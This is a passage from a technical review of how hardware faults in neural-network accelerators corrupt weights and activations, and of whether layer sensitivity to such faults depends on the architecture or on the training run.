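He and colleagues checked these predictions against a simulation of the circuit. In all 8,262 cases where a fault in a data register changed an output, the predicted set of wrong outputs and their values matched the simulation exactly. The table is therefore reliable for this accelerator, but other designs reuse values differently.

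The path ends at a single multiplier, where a transient fault at one input corrupts one product. Suppose the weight is 3 and the activation is 40, both 8-bit integers, so the correct product is 120. A flip that adds 64 to the weight gives 67 × 40 = 2,680, an error of 2,560. The same flip in the activation gives 3 × 104 = 312, an error of 192. In each case, the error is the change in the faulty input multiplied by the other input.

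If the fault forces an input to zero, however, it doesn't matter which input it is, because 0 × 40 and 3 × 0 are both zero. An experiment that only sets multiplier inputs to zero therefore cannot distinguish weight faults from activation faults at a single multiplier, and neither can one that overwrites the product, as Masar and colleagues did. The two kinds of fault have different effects only if the faulty value is non-zero or if several multipliers share the faulty register.

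The effect of a multiplier input stuck at 1 depends on whether that input carries the weight or the activation. If it carries the weight, the product equals the activation, which is never negative after ReLU, so the errors tend to add up in one direction. If it carries the activation, the product equals the weight, so the multiplier contributes the same amount whatever the image contains.

A hardware fault often leaves only one bit stuck. *FLARE* (2026), a method for locating defective MAC units, describes a stuck bit in a weight register as an error that the hardware adds to the loaded weight and that therefore enters every product computed there. In two's complement, 3 is 00000011 and −3 is 11111101. If the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1, it turns 3 into 67 but does not change −3 or many other negative weights, because they already have a 1 there. Activations after ReLU are never negative and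 are mostly small, so the same defect at the activation input adds 64 nearly every time. A bit stuck at 0 in that position would rarely change an activation.

### Which values pass through a faulty unit

A permanent fault affects every product that the chip routes through the defective part. The dataflow, the plan for moving numbers through the grid of MAC units, determines which products these are. In a weight-stationary dataflow, each unit keeps one weight while activations stream past it. An input-stationary dataflow keeps the activations in place and streams the weights. In an output-stationary dataflow, each unit keeps the running total for one output while weights and activations stream past.

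Vacca, Azimi and Sterpone (2024), in *ZOR*, traced the effects of a single defective unit under the first two plans. Partial sums flow down each column of the grid, so a defective unit spoils the output of its column. In the weight-stationary plan, each column computes one filter, so the fault spoils an entire feature map. In the input-stationary plan, each column handles one image position for all filters, so the fault spoils that position in every map.

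The grid had 14 columns. For the layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 maps, one bad column in the weight-stationary plan would handle four or five of the 64 filters and so corrupt four or five whole feature maps. In the input-stationary plan, it would corrupt 73 or 74 of the 1,024 positions in each of the 64 maps. Either way, about one output in 14 would be wrong. The comparison therefore tests the effect of how errors are arranged while holding their number nearly constant.

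Vacca and colleagues used an FPGA to test two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. They injected 5,000 structural faults, each in one MAC unit, and tested every fault under both plans. Under the input-stationary plan, 30 per cent fewer faults caused misclassifications in the digit network and 18 per cent fewer in the CIFAR-10 network. They reason that the network can treat scattered wrong values as noise but cannot make up for a feature map that is wrong throughout. The experiment used only ten images per fault, so the percentages are rough.

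They also tried rotating the weights so that each filter used a different column for each input channel. This kept the weight-stationary plan but spread the damage from a bad column over all filters, and it brought nearly the same improvement, 31 and 16 per cent. Only the schedule had changed, with the weights and the defect kept the same, so a list of critical channels for a chip with a permanent fault is partly a list of the filters that share a column with the fault.

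The effect of a fault also depends on which register in a unit is defective. In a weight-stationary grid, a faulty activation register corrupts the activations passed to all the units to its right, while a faulty weight register corrupts only its own column. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) uses this difference to find defects in a running chip. Errors in several consecutive columns indicate a faulty activation register just to the left of the first wrong column. In the network, the activation fault affects a block of neighbouring channels, and the weight fault affects one channel in each pass through the grid.

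Other dataflows can reverse these roles. Tonetto and colleagues simulated an 8 × 8 output-stationary grid in which the weights travel from left to right. When they flipped bits in the weight registers while the grid computed part of ResNet-50, faults in the first columns were the most likely to corrupt the layer's output. Multiplying by a zero activation hides the error, but a weight corrupted in an early column is still multiplied by many activations as it moves right. If half of the activations were zero, independently of each other, a corrupted weight with one column left would have a 50 per cent chance of having no effect, and one with eight columns left would have a 0.4 per cent chance.

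At the hardware level, whether it is more dangerous to corrupt the weight or the activation therefore depends on which of the two the chip passes from unit to unit.

### How the values themselves matter

Whether a fault changes the final result usually depends on the size of the output error. He and colleagues studied faults that made a single output wrong in three networks using 16-bit floating-point numbers. Errors of no more than 100 changed the final result in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, compared with more than 45 per cent for larger errors. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, similarly found that most faults that changed AlexNet's prediction had moved an activation far from its correct value.

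Weights and activations have different distributions, so flipping the same bit produces errors of different sizes. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) measured how often such flips made a correct classification wrong in three pre-trained networks that used 32-bit floating-point numbers. They flipped one random bit per image, either in a weight or in an activation that a layer had just computed. Each rate comes from ten rounds of 10,000 injections.

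| Network | Weight faults that caused an error | Activation faults that caused an error | Share of these errors from the top exponent bit (weights / activations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 99.8% / 96.1% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 99.7% / 39.7% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 1.3% | 99.5% / 24.5% |

Weight faults were worse than activation faults in all three networks, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Geissler and colleagues attribute this to the number of values affected, since a wrong weight corrupts many of the layer's outputs, while a wrong activation is at first a single wrong value.

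The last column suggests that the distribution of values also contributes. One flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit. The rates in the table imply that such a flip changed the prediction roughly 57 to 77 per cent of the time in a weight, but in an activation only about 40 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, 20 per cent for VGG-16 and 10 per cent for AlexNet. The weights are all close enough to zero that this flip makes them enormous. Activations have a broader range, and the largest fault-free values in any layer reached about 45 in ResNet-50, 170 in AlexNet and 360 in VGG-16. Any value of 2 or more already has a 1 in the top exponent bit, so flipping it makes the value tiny. An activation of exactly zero, which is common after ReLU, becomes 2, a modest error by comparison.

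Weight faults cause more errors than activation faults, but those errors may be less dangerous. In a ResNet-50 that Geissler and colleagues retrained on traffic camera images, weight faults most often turned other classes into "car". Activation faults most often turned objects into "background", which could lead a vehicle to ignore a pedestrian. A higher share of the errors from activation faults was therefore critical for safety, a difference that would not show up in a profile that counts every changed prediction equally.

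In 8-bit networks, the quantisation scales take the role of the exponent. A scale is the real value of one integer step, and weights and activations have separate scales. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5 and the largest activation is 6, a weight step is worth about 0.004 and an activation step about 0.047. A flip worth 64 steps then changes a weight by 0.25 and an activation by 3. The activation error is twelve times as large but may do less harm if it is multiplied by a small weight. In the earlier example, with a weight of 3 steps and an activation of 40, the weight error changed the product by 2,560 and the activation error changed it by 192.

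The right shift after the sum then reduces both errors. A shift of eight places divides them by 256, so the weight error changes the output by ten steps and the activation error changes it by one step at most. With a shift of six places, the changes would be 40 steps and three steps. The shift depends on the range of values in each layer, so a flip that changes the output of one layer may have no effect in another. If retraining changes those ranges, it can change how layers rank in sensitivity even when their reach stays the same.

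### Measurements by register and by layer

In *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018) compared faults in weight and activation inputs in a simulated circuit. Their network is fully connected, not convolutional. It has six layers of neurons with five stages of multiplication between them, and classifies handwritten digits using 16-bit fixed-point numbers. They injected faults separately into the registers for inputs, weights and intermediate sums, and took the median error of 1,000 trials.

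Faults in the input registers did the least damage, those in the weight registers did more, and those in the registers for intermediate sums did the most. Each register takes a new value in every clock cycle, and a fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image, so a weight error does not spread to many outputs as it would in a convolution. The ranking comes mainly from the sizes of the values involved. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so all their bits stand for fractions and no flip can make them large. Weight errors can be larger, but they are multiplied by inputs, 84.5 per cent of which are below 0.1. An error in an intermediate sum passes to the next adder at full size. Bits stuck at 1 did more harm than bits stuck at 0 because the registers held 6.5 times as many zeros as ones.

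Salami and colleagues also injected faults one layer at a time and found that the layers' relative sensitivity depended on how long the fault lasted. Permanent faults did less damage in layers closer to the output, while transient faults did more. Permanent faults do more damage in early layers because those layers run for longer. With 64 multipliers, the first stage needs 784 × 1,024 / 64 = 12,544 clock cycles and the last needs 20, so a permanent fault has over 600 times as many chances to corrupt a product in the first stage. A transient fault lasts one cycle in either stage, but the error from an early one must pass through more activation functions, any of which may suppress it.

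The layer results are not broken down by the three kinds of register, so they show a reversal between permanent and transient faults, not between weights and activations. Still, the same trained network gave opposite layer trends under two ordinary fault models.

Running time matters for transient faults too, once they arrive at random moments. Tyagi and colleagues simulated where random flips in the registers of NVIDIA's accelerator would land in LeNet-5. The chance of hitting a given value in the last layer was about a hundred times lower than in earlier layers, because the chip finishes the last layer quickly and its values spend little time in the registers. The chances for weights and activations also differed from each other. Tyagi and colleagues therefore weight the accuracy under each fault by the probability *p*(*j*) that the fault occurs:

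$$RA = \sum_j p(j)\,A(j)$$

Here *A*(*j*) is the network's accuracy when fault *j* occurs, and *RA* is the expected accuracy given that some fault has occurred. A campaign that injects the same number of faults into every layer measures *A* but not *p*, so the layer it identifies as most critical can be one that real faults seldom hit.

The layer trend also varies among convolutional networks. Li and colleagues injected transient faults and found that later layers were more sensitive in AlexNet and CaffeNet, where normalisation shrinks large errors from early layers. In NiN, which lacks such normalisation, sensitivity was fairly similar across layers. In contrast, *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators* (2020) reports that the first layer was by far the most vulnerable in networks with one-bit or two-bit weights. Those experiments let faults accumulate over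 the life of the accelerator. If the flipped bits stayed wrong from image to image, they would have acted more like the permanent faults studied by Salami and colleagues, which could explain part of the difference.

In 8-bit convolutional networks, whether a fault hits a weight or an activation may matter less than whether it hits an input or the sum. Jonckers and colleagues flipped single bits in each type of register of a weight-stationary grid. In all three networks they tested, very few wrong classifications came from the 8-bit registers for weights and activations, and most came from the 32-bit registers for partial sums and the accumulators. A flipped bit in an 8-bit input changes a product by at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, whereas a flip in the second-highest bit of a 32-bit total changes it by more than a billion. The accumulator also holds its value for longer, while it adds up successive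 partial sums. The partial-sum registers became less sensitive as the grid grew.

This seems to conflict with Geissler and colleagues, who found that single flips in weights and activations quite often changed predictions. The change from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers probably accounts for most of the difference. The location of the fault also matters, since Geissler and colleagues corrupted a stored weight for the entire layer, while Jonckers and colleagues corrupted a register at one random moment. A designer who relied on the Geissler study would protect the weights, while one who relied on the Jonckers study would protect the accumulators.

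Few experiments test each multiplier input separately in each layer. Bires and colleagues ran separate campaigns for weights and activations in each layer, but injected faults into values in software, not at the inputs of a circuit. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) comes closer to the hardware. It places single stuck bits in the weight registers of a grid of units, in the links that carry values to the right and in the links that carry values down, and reports average test accuracy for each site and bit position. Jonckers and colleagues likewise give one figure per register type for a whole network. None of these studies profiles individual channels for each multiplier input, so the expectation that the two channel rankings overlap rests only on the arithmetic of convolution.

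## The case that sensitivity comes from the architecture

How far a wrong weight or activation spreads depends on the sizes of the layers, which do not change when the network is retrained with a new seed. Supporters of the architectural view add that the design also fixes how many layers an error must pass through before the output, where skip connections supply an uncorrupted copy of the signal, and how many other channels can compensate for a damaged one. If these features account for most of the damage, a retrained network should have much the same critical layers as the original.

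### Depth, skip connections and width

After a fault, each later layer can shrink the error or enlarge it. Bacellar and colleagues model this with a gain λ, the factor by which a layer multiplies the typical size of an error passing through it. If each layer also adds new errors with variance ν, the error variance *E* grows from one layer to the next as

$$E_{l+1} = \lambda^2 E_l + \nu$$

When λ is below 1, the variance levels off at ν/(1 − λ²) as the network gets deeper. When λ is 1, the variance grows in proportion to the number of layers, and when λ is above 1, it grows exponentially.

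A single fault introduces no new errors after the first, so ν is zero and each layer multiplies the variance by λ². Over ten layers, a gain of 0.9 reduces the variance to 12 per cent of its original value, while a gain of 1.1 increases it almost sevenfold. Early faults would therefore do less harm than late faults of the same size in the network with a gain of 0.9, and more harm in the network with a gain of 1.1.

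The architecture sets the number of layers, but the gain depends on the learned weights, so this mechanism is only partly architectural. Supporters can answer that the design also limits the gain. Many architectures include batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard range and should keep the gain similar from seed to seed. Bacellar and colleagues warn of "error avalanches" in deep networks that lack skip connections or careful normalisation, and a designer chooses both before training starts.

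If a fault corrupts the convolutions in a residual block (the group of layers that one skip connection bypasses), the next block still receives the original input through the skip connection. *NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chips for satellites, describes this as a parallel, redundant path. However, the skip connection doesn't protect against an error already present in the block's input. Such an error enters both paths, and every later skip connection passes it on at full size.

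Some skip connections also contain a convolution. Between stages of a ResNet, the feature maps halve in height and width while the number of channels doubles, so the first block of a stage needs an extra convolution, called a downsampling layer, to make the sizes match before it can add its input. A fault in that layer corrupts the skip connection's copy of the input, which should have been clean. These vulnerable layers are in the same places in every training run.

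Width can provide redundancy. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, flipped each weight bit in three small networks designed to compress data from a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider. They counted a bit as sensitive if flipping it changed the network's error at all:

| Network | Layers | Weight bits | Sensitive bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Two fully connected | 10,240 | 100% |
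| Medium | One convolutional (8 filters), one fully connected | 12,720 | 63.5% |
| Large | One convolutional (32 filters), one fully connected | 61,344 | 6.5% |

Even the absolute number of sensitive bits fell, from 10,240 to about 4,000. But the networks also differ in their types of layer and number of bits per weight, so width may not explain the whole trend. A fourth network in the same study, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 459,520 weight bits, was far larger than the other three, yet 82.7 per cent of its bits were sensitive. The comparison is loose because its task and measure of error were different, but size alone clearly does not guarantee redundancy.

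Hua and colleagues varied the design of a convolutional layer, corrupting 0.1 per cent of the values each time. The errors in the layer's output became larger as the filters grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7. This is consistent with larger filters having more weights to corrupt. With 64 input channels, a 1 × 1 filter has 64 weights, of which 0.06 would be wrong on average at this rate, while a 7 × 7 filter has 3,136 weights, of which about three would be wrong.

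They then kept the filters at 3 × 3, varied the number of channels, and measured the effect of faults by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the faulty feature map is closer to the correct one. Layers of intermediate width had the highest PSNR. Hua and colleagues suggest that a layer with eight channels has too little redundancy to compensate for errors, while one with more than 64 has so many parameters that, at a constant fault rate, errors accumulate. Bacellar and colleagues also find a disadvantage to width, because the part of the error caused by a consistent bias grows with the square of the number of inputs to a sum.

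These experiments deliberately vary the architecture, which few others do. However, they measure errors in a layer's output, not wrong predictions. They show that the design affects the size of an error, but how much that error affects the prediction depends on what the later layers do with it.

### Layer profiles of different architectures

Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020) turned the architectural view into an explicit theory in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*. They proposed that a network's reliability depends on its general architecture, the relative positions of its layers, and each layer's number of filters, filter size and output size. They based this on experiments with their InjectTF tools, which flip bits in the results of single operations or whole layers.

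Their smallest network had 12 layers and recognised traffic signs with about 96 per cent accuracy. They flipped one random bit in one random output value of a chosen layer, repeated this 100 times per layer, and compared the predictions with those of the fault-free network. The last layer was the most critical, as expected, because no later layer can mask its errors. Two pairs of stacked convolutional layers, one near the input and one deeper in the network, showed the same pattern of sensitivity. The two pairs had learned different weights, so the resemblance favours the architectural explanation, although two pairs are a small sample.

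VGG-16 and VGG-19, tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, showed the opposite trend. The first pooling layers were the most critical, and the convolutional layers became less critical from one block to the next. The two networks had matching profiles in their first six and last three layers. Beyer and colleagues attribute this match to shared starting weights, because the first four convolutional layers and the three fully connected layers of both networks began training from the same values. The two runs were therefore not independent, so the match does not show that the pattern would survive a new training run. However, Beyer and colleagues also note that the profiles look similar overall, including in the middle layers, which started from random weights.

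In another traffic-sign network, faults in additions did more harm than faults in multiplications, even though the network contained fewer additions. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to the network's activation function, which processes positive and negative values in separate branches and then adds them. Nearly every layer's output passes through such an addition. This explanation does not involve the learned weights, so if it is correct, faults in additions should also do more harm in a retrained copy.

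*RAPID-DNN* compares more architectures. It gives layer profiles for five pre-trained networks under seven kinds of fault, including flips of low-order bits, high-order bits and sign bits, and bursts of errors. In each trial, faults hit one per cent of the values in a single layer, and 50 trials per layer varied their locations. The scores below are the average loss of accuracy across all kinds of fault, in weights and activations together, on 512 ImageNet photographs:

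| Network | Most sensitive layer | Loss (points) | Next most sensitive layer | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Second convolution | 57.9 | First convolution | 36.4 |
| SqueezeNet | First convolution | 31.5 | First layer of the first listed module (Fire2) | 24.1 |
| ResNet-18 | First convolution | 39.3 | First convolution of the first residual block | 15.9 |
| VGG-16 | Final fully connected layer | 18.3 | Second convolution | 15.1 |
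| MobileNetV2 | 1 × 1 convolution in block 2 | 20.4 | 1 × 1 convolution in block 7 | 18.4 |

Because the critical layers are in different places in different networks, *RAPID-DNN* concludes that sensitivity depends strongly on the architecture. But like most fault-injection studies, it tested only one set of weights per architecture. The 50 trials varied the fault locations within that one trained network, so the differences between networks could come from the architectures, the particular training runs, or both.

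Supporters can point to the size of the differences in ResNet-18, where the first convolution loses more than twice as many points as any other layer. For the training run to explain this, a new seed would have to close the 23-point gap or make another layer more sensitive than the first convolution. That seems unlikely for a layer whose errors pass through the entire network, but the experiment does not rule it out.

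The two studies rank the layers of VGG-16 differently. Beyer and colleagues flipped a single bit in a layer's output and found the early pooling layers most critical. *RAPID-DNN* injected faults into one per cent of a layer's weights or activations and ranked the final layer first. Because these fault models differ greatly, the disagreement does not count against the architectural view.

Hua and colleagues corrupted 0.1 per cent of the weights and inputs of each convolution in an 8-bit ResNet-50 and measured the PSNR of the network's final feature map. The first convolution, which has no skip connection around it, was by far the most fragile. Among the remaining layers, those in later stages were less robust than those in earlier ones. Within a residual block, robustness typically increased from the first of the three convolutions to the third.

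This regularity within blocks is better evidence that sensitivity comes from the architecture than a comparison between networks is. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, each with different weights. If most of them show the same order of sensitivity, position within the block probably matters more than the weights. Still, all 16 blocks learned their weights together in one training run, so they are not independent evidence.

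The ranking also depends on the measure. In a second experiment, Hua and colleagues corrupted one per cent of each layer's weights and recorded the largest relative drop in accuracy. On the full set of 3,925 images, a convolution in the last stage ranked first at 25.3 per cent, followed by that stage's downsampling layer at 16.2 per cent. The network's first convolution, the worst by PSNR, reached only 5.4 per cent. On a preliminary sample of 100 images, the top two layers were in the opposite order. Two identical networks could therefore appear to have different critical layers because the experimenter used too few images.

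Five of the ten most sensitive layers in that experiment are in the first block of a stage, where the skip connection contains a convolution. The network has four such blocks, which hold only 16 of its 53 convolutions. This fits the idea that faults do more damage where no clean copy of the block's input bypasses them.

Evidence from a physical chip covers only whole networks. Kučerák and colleagues applied 256 electromagnetic pulses per network. Accuracy collapsed and did not recover after 24 per cent of pulses for ResNet-18, 31 per cent for ResNet-50 and 19 per cent for VGG-11. The device hung or failed in 40 per cent of trials with VGG-11, compared with 19 per cent with either ResNet. The researchers could not time the pulses precisely enough to target single layers, and they tested only one device, so they treat the ranking of architectures as a hypothesis for further work.

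### Resetting layers to their starting weights

Machine-learning researchers reached a similar conclusion about critical layers without studying hardware. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained a network, put one layer's weights back to the random values they had before training, and left all other layers as they were. They then measured the test error without any further training. In symbols, if θ⁰ stands for the starting weights and θᵀ for the final ones, resetting layer *d* of a network with *D* layers gives

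$$(\theta_1^T,\;\dots,\;\theta_{d-1}^T,\;\theta_d^0,\;\theta_{d+1}^T,\;\dots,\;\theta_D^T)$$

They call a layer critical if the reset clearly increases the error and "ambient" if it makes almost no difference.

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were critical and the late layers ambient. In ResNets, critical layers appeared throughout the network. Zhang and colleagues interpret each stage of a ResNet as a small network with a pattern like VGG's. The blocks after the first in each stage mostly had little individual effect. Resetting one of them in a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10 raised the error from 8.54 to only 8.74 per cent on average.

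Many of these blocks even tolerated new random weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the skip connection dominates the block's output. Many more blocks were sensitive on ImageNet, a harder task than CIFAR-10, especially in smaller networks such as ResNet-18.

They conclude from the regularity of these patterns that "we can usually identify ambient layers purely from the network architectures". They need this claim because some mathematical limits on a network's error on new data become tighter when fewer parameters count, but a layer can be left out only if we know it is ambient before seeing the training data. If the claim holds, chip designers could also decide which layers to protect before anyone trains the network.

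However, Zhang and colleagues report repeating only one of these layer results over five random initialisations, and that result is for fully connected networks. They trained networks of several widths on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, reset one layer at a time, and averaged the added error over all layers except the first. This average fell as the networks became wider, more clearly on MNIST. They don't mention repeating the VGG and ResNet profiles in this way. The standard deviations they give for the ResNets, such as an average error of 38.54 ± 5.36 per cent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, describe the spread between blocks, not between training runs.

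Where the average damage over the upper layers was close to zero in every run, none of those layers can have added much error, so all of them were ambient each time. This is a limited case of a pattern that survives new seeds, because an average over layers cannot show whether the layers kept their order.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and ResNet-50 with batch normalisation. The patterns remained pronounced. Each setting requires its own training run, so this result supports the architectural view, and does so more strongly if the runs also started from different random weights. Their VGG networks of different depths also have similar patterns, which would be unlikely if chance in training decided which layers became critical.

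Even so, resetting a layer differs from a hardware fault. A reset replaces every weight in the layer with a small value from the start of training, whereas a flipped exponent bit changes one weight and may make it extremely large. The test also depends on how much training changed each layer. In VGG-16, the late layers that tolerated the reset had changed less during training, on average, than the early ones, so the reset altered them less. A layer could pass this test because training barely changed it and still fail badly when a bit flips.

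In the fully connected network on MNIST, a layer's sensitivity depended on the type of damage. Putting the upper layers back to their original random weights did little harm, but giving any one layer new random weights reduced the network to guessing, so the upper layers were ambient under the first kind of damage and critical under the second. The effects of damaging several layers also don't simply add up. Resetting all the individually ambient layers of a ResNet-152 at once gave poor results, although Zhang and colleagues found a different selection of about half the layers that they could reset together.

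Supporters can reply that the reset test and bit flips sometimes identify the same places. Using single bit flips, Beyer and colleagues also found the early part of VGG most critical. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2019) introduced a measure of how critical each layer or block is, based on the shape of the low-error region between its starting and final weights. The measure explained why some architectures perform better than others on new data, where earlier measures had failed. This connects criticality to architecture, but for accuracy on new images and not for resistance to faults.

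### Opposite trends with depth

Even if the architecture determines sensitivity, no rule based on position alone, such as "early layers are always the most critical", fits all of the following results. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the lower layers of convolutional networks were more fragile when their weights changed. But the traffic-sign network of Beyer and colleagues was weakest at its last layer, and the later stages of Hua and colleagues' ResNet-50 were less robust than the early ones. Salami and colleagues found opposite trends in a single network, depending on how long the fault lasted.

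Some of the contradictions disappear when one accounts for layer size. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) reports that faults in fully connected layers did more damage than faults in convolutional layers. Weng and colleagues found the reverse in their medium-sized detector network, but they flipped one bit at a time, whereas the other experiment flipped each bit with a fixed probability. In the detector network, the fully connected layer has 2,048 weights and the convolution has 72. At a fixed rate per weight, the fully connected layer would receive about 28 times as many faults, which could easily outweigh the greater harm of each fault in the convolution.

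The best reply to the objection about depth may be that layer order is only one feature of an architecture, and its features can have opposing effects. An early layer has more layers after it, which could mask an error or amplify it. A late layer often has more weights, each of which usually affects fewer outputs. The balance of these effects can differ between VGG and ResNet but still be the same in every VGG-16, provided the fault model stays the same.

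The reply makes the theory harder to refute, though, because if the critical layers may be anywhere, a supporter can attribute any single profile to the architecture after seeing it. The theory becomes testable only when it predicts the profile of a network that nobody has trained yet. For an 8-bit ResNet-50 with a new seed, for example, it predicts that the network's first convolution will again have the lowest PSNR, and that in most residual blocks the first convolution will be more fragile than the third.

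## The case that sensitivity comes from the training run

A hardware fault corrupts a number, and training determines most of the numbers in a network. Training sets the size of every weight, the outliers that widen the range a layer's number format must cover, and how heavily later layers rely on each feature. Because a new seed changes all of these, supporters of the training-run view expect it to change which layers and channels are critical, even though the architecture stays the same.

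### How learned values set the damage

Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, a method for training fault-tolerant networks, estimate the damage from flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight. For weight *i* in layer *l*, the estimate is

$$d_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}\right|\,\Delta_l,\qquad \Delta_l = 128\cdot\frac{\max|W_l|}{127}$$

Training determines both the first factor, which is the size of the weight's gradient, and Δ, which is the distance the flip moves the weight. In two's complement, a sign flip moves every weight in the layer by the same distance, slightly more than the layer's largest weight.

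One outlier can therefore make a whole layer fragile. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, a sign flip moves whichever weight it hits by about 0.5. If training leaves a single weight at 3, the same flip moves any weight in the layer by about 3. *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) describes a VGG-11 from another research group that had one weight of about 3 in each layer and all the others close to zero. Ten well-chosen bit flips ruined it, whereas networks trained with that group's code normally needed about 56. None of the five VGG-11 networks that Hector and colleagues trained had such outliers. They do not explain where the outliers came from, so the case does not show how often a new seed produces them.

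How many channels an outlier affects depends on how the chip stores weights. *SANAI* (2026), a method for correcting errors in stored weights, uses a separate scale for each output channel instead of one for the whole layer. An outlier then enlarges errors only in its own channel, so the size of the error from a sign flip depends on the largest weight that the channel's filter has learned.

The damage is also concentrated in a small share of the weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Rahaman and Bhunia found that 1 per cent of the weights accounted for 19.5 per cent of the estimated damage from sign flips. The most sensitive weight scored at least 10,000 times as high as the median one. If so few weights account for so much of the damage, a training run that puts them in different layers or channels could produce a different sensitivity profile.

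### Twenty networks that differ only in seed

Pyne and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about seeds. They trained 20 copies of VGG12 on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. They flipped random bits across all the weights of each network, running 50 trials at every bit error rate. For each network, they recorded the highest bit error rate at which the classification error rose by no more than 0.5, 1, 5 or 10 per cent of its original value.

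With weights in two's complement, the most tolerant network withstood up to four times the bit error rate of the least tolerant one at the 0.5 and 1 per cent limits, and 4.5 times at the 5 per cent limit. Pyne and colleagues estimate that assuming a retrained network is as tolerant as its predecessor could increase the number of misclassified images by more than 5 per cent.

Some of this variation may be measurement error, since the strictest limit allows only about four extra mistakes on the whole test set. Pyne and colleagues do not report how much the result for one network would change if they measured it again.

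They also compared all the networks against a common baseline, the error of the least accurate one. The tolerable rates then differed by a factor of up to 16 at the 0.5 per cent limit, but at the 10 per cent limit every network was within a factor of 1.5 of the same rate. The figure they cite for the 10 per cent result uses sign-magnitude weights, so it does not show that the rates agree as closely for two's complement.

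Much of the 16-fold range comes from differences in accuracy before any faults occur. The fault-free errors ran from 7.5 to 8.6 per cent. A limit 0.5 per cent above the worst of these is 8.643 per cent, which leaves the least accurate network a margin of 0.043 percentage points and the most accurate one 1.143 points, about 27 times as much. When the limit is 10 per cent above the worst error, the margins are 0.86 and 1.96 points, a factor of only 2.3.

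The shape of the error curve is another reason the networks differ less when a larger increase in errors is acceptable. Error rises slowly at first, then steeply once the bit error rate passes a point that is nearly the same for all 20 networks. An engineer who can accept a 10 per cent increase in errors can therefore use almost the same bit error rate limit after retraining, while one who needs a much stricter guarantee has to test each new network.

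The seed matters less when weights are stored in sign-magnitude than in two's complement. At the 0.5 per cent limit, with each network measured against its own baseline, the networks differed by a factor of up to four in two's complement but only 2.6 in sign-magnitude. At the 10 per cent limit, Pyne and colleagues report over six times less variation with sign-magnitude. Flipping the sign bit changes a small weight far more in two's complement, and whether that larger error ruins a layer depends on the particular weights around it. Sign-magnitude prevents most of these extreme errors, which removes much of the difference between seeds.

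These results show that the seed affects the tolerance of whole networks, but not whether it affects the layer profile, because Pyne and colleagues injected faults into all the layers at once and obtained one tolerable rate per network at each limit. Their software can restrict faults to chosen layers, so they could have measured 20 layer profiles from the same 20 networks.

### Five seeds and the most damaging flips

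Hector and colleagues compared seeds by searching for especially damaging bit flips, rather than flipping bits at random, and counting how many it took to reduce accuracy to a given level. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, using five seeds for each architecture, and measured every network with five different sets of images. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the five seeds.

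| Accuracy after the flips | ResNet-20: flips needed | Ratio | VGG-11: flips needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 2.8 | 6.6 to 9.0 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 3.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 | 1.5 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 3.9 | 42.6 to 113.2 | 2.7 |

An accuracy of 11 per cent is barely better than guessing among ten classes. The flip counts at this level are noisy, especially for VGG-11. The network that needed 113.2 flips on average had a standard deviation of 52 flips across the five image sets, so part of the difference between seeds comes from the choice of images.

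The effect of the seed is harder to dismiss for ResNet-20. One of the five networks was the most fragile at all four accuracy levels, and at the lowest level it needed 7.0 flips while the other four needed between 18.8 and 27.4. The appendix, which uses the same seeds and training settings, lists this network as the most accurate of the five, at 88.6 per cent, so checking accuracy after retraining would not have revealed the weakness.

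The seeds diverge here as the damage grows, whereas they converged in the experiment by Pyne and colleagues. But the two studies cover different ranges of damage. For a network with an 8.6 per cent error rate, a 10 per cent increase in that rate is less than one percentage point, while the mildest level in the table is a loss of more than ten points. The bit flips also differ, since a search for the worst bits depends on a few extreme weights, while random flips mostly land on ordinary ones.

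A table of damage by layer for each seed would give direct evidence of whether the profile stays the same after retraining. The appendix has layer tables for both architectures, but they give only averages. They also appear to come from networks trained for 160 epochs (passes through the training data), while the networks in the table above were trained for 40. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the fragile ResNet-20 was weak in the same layers as the others.

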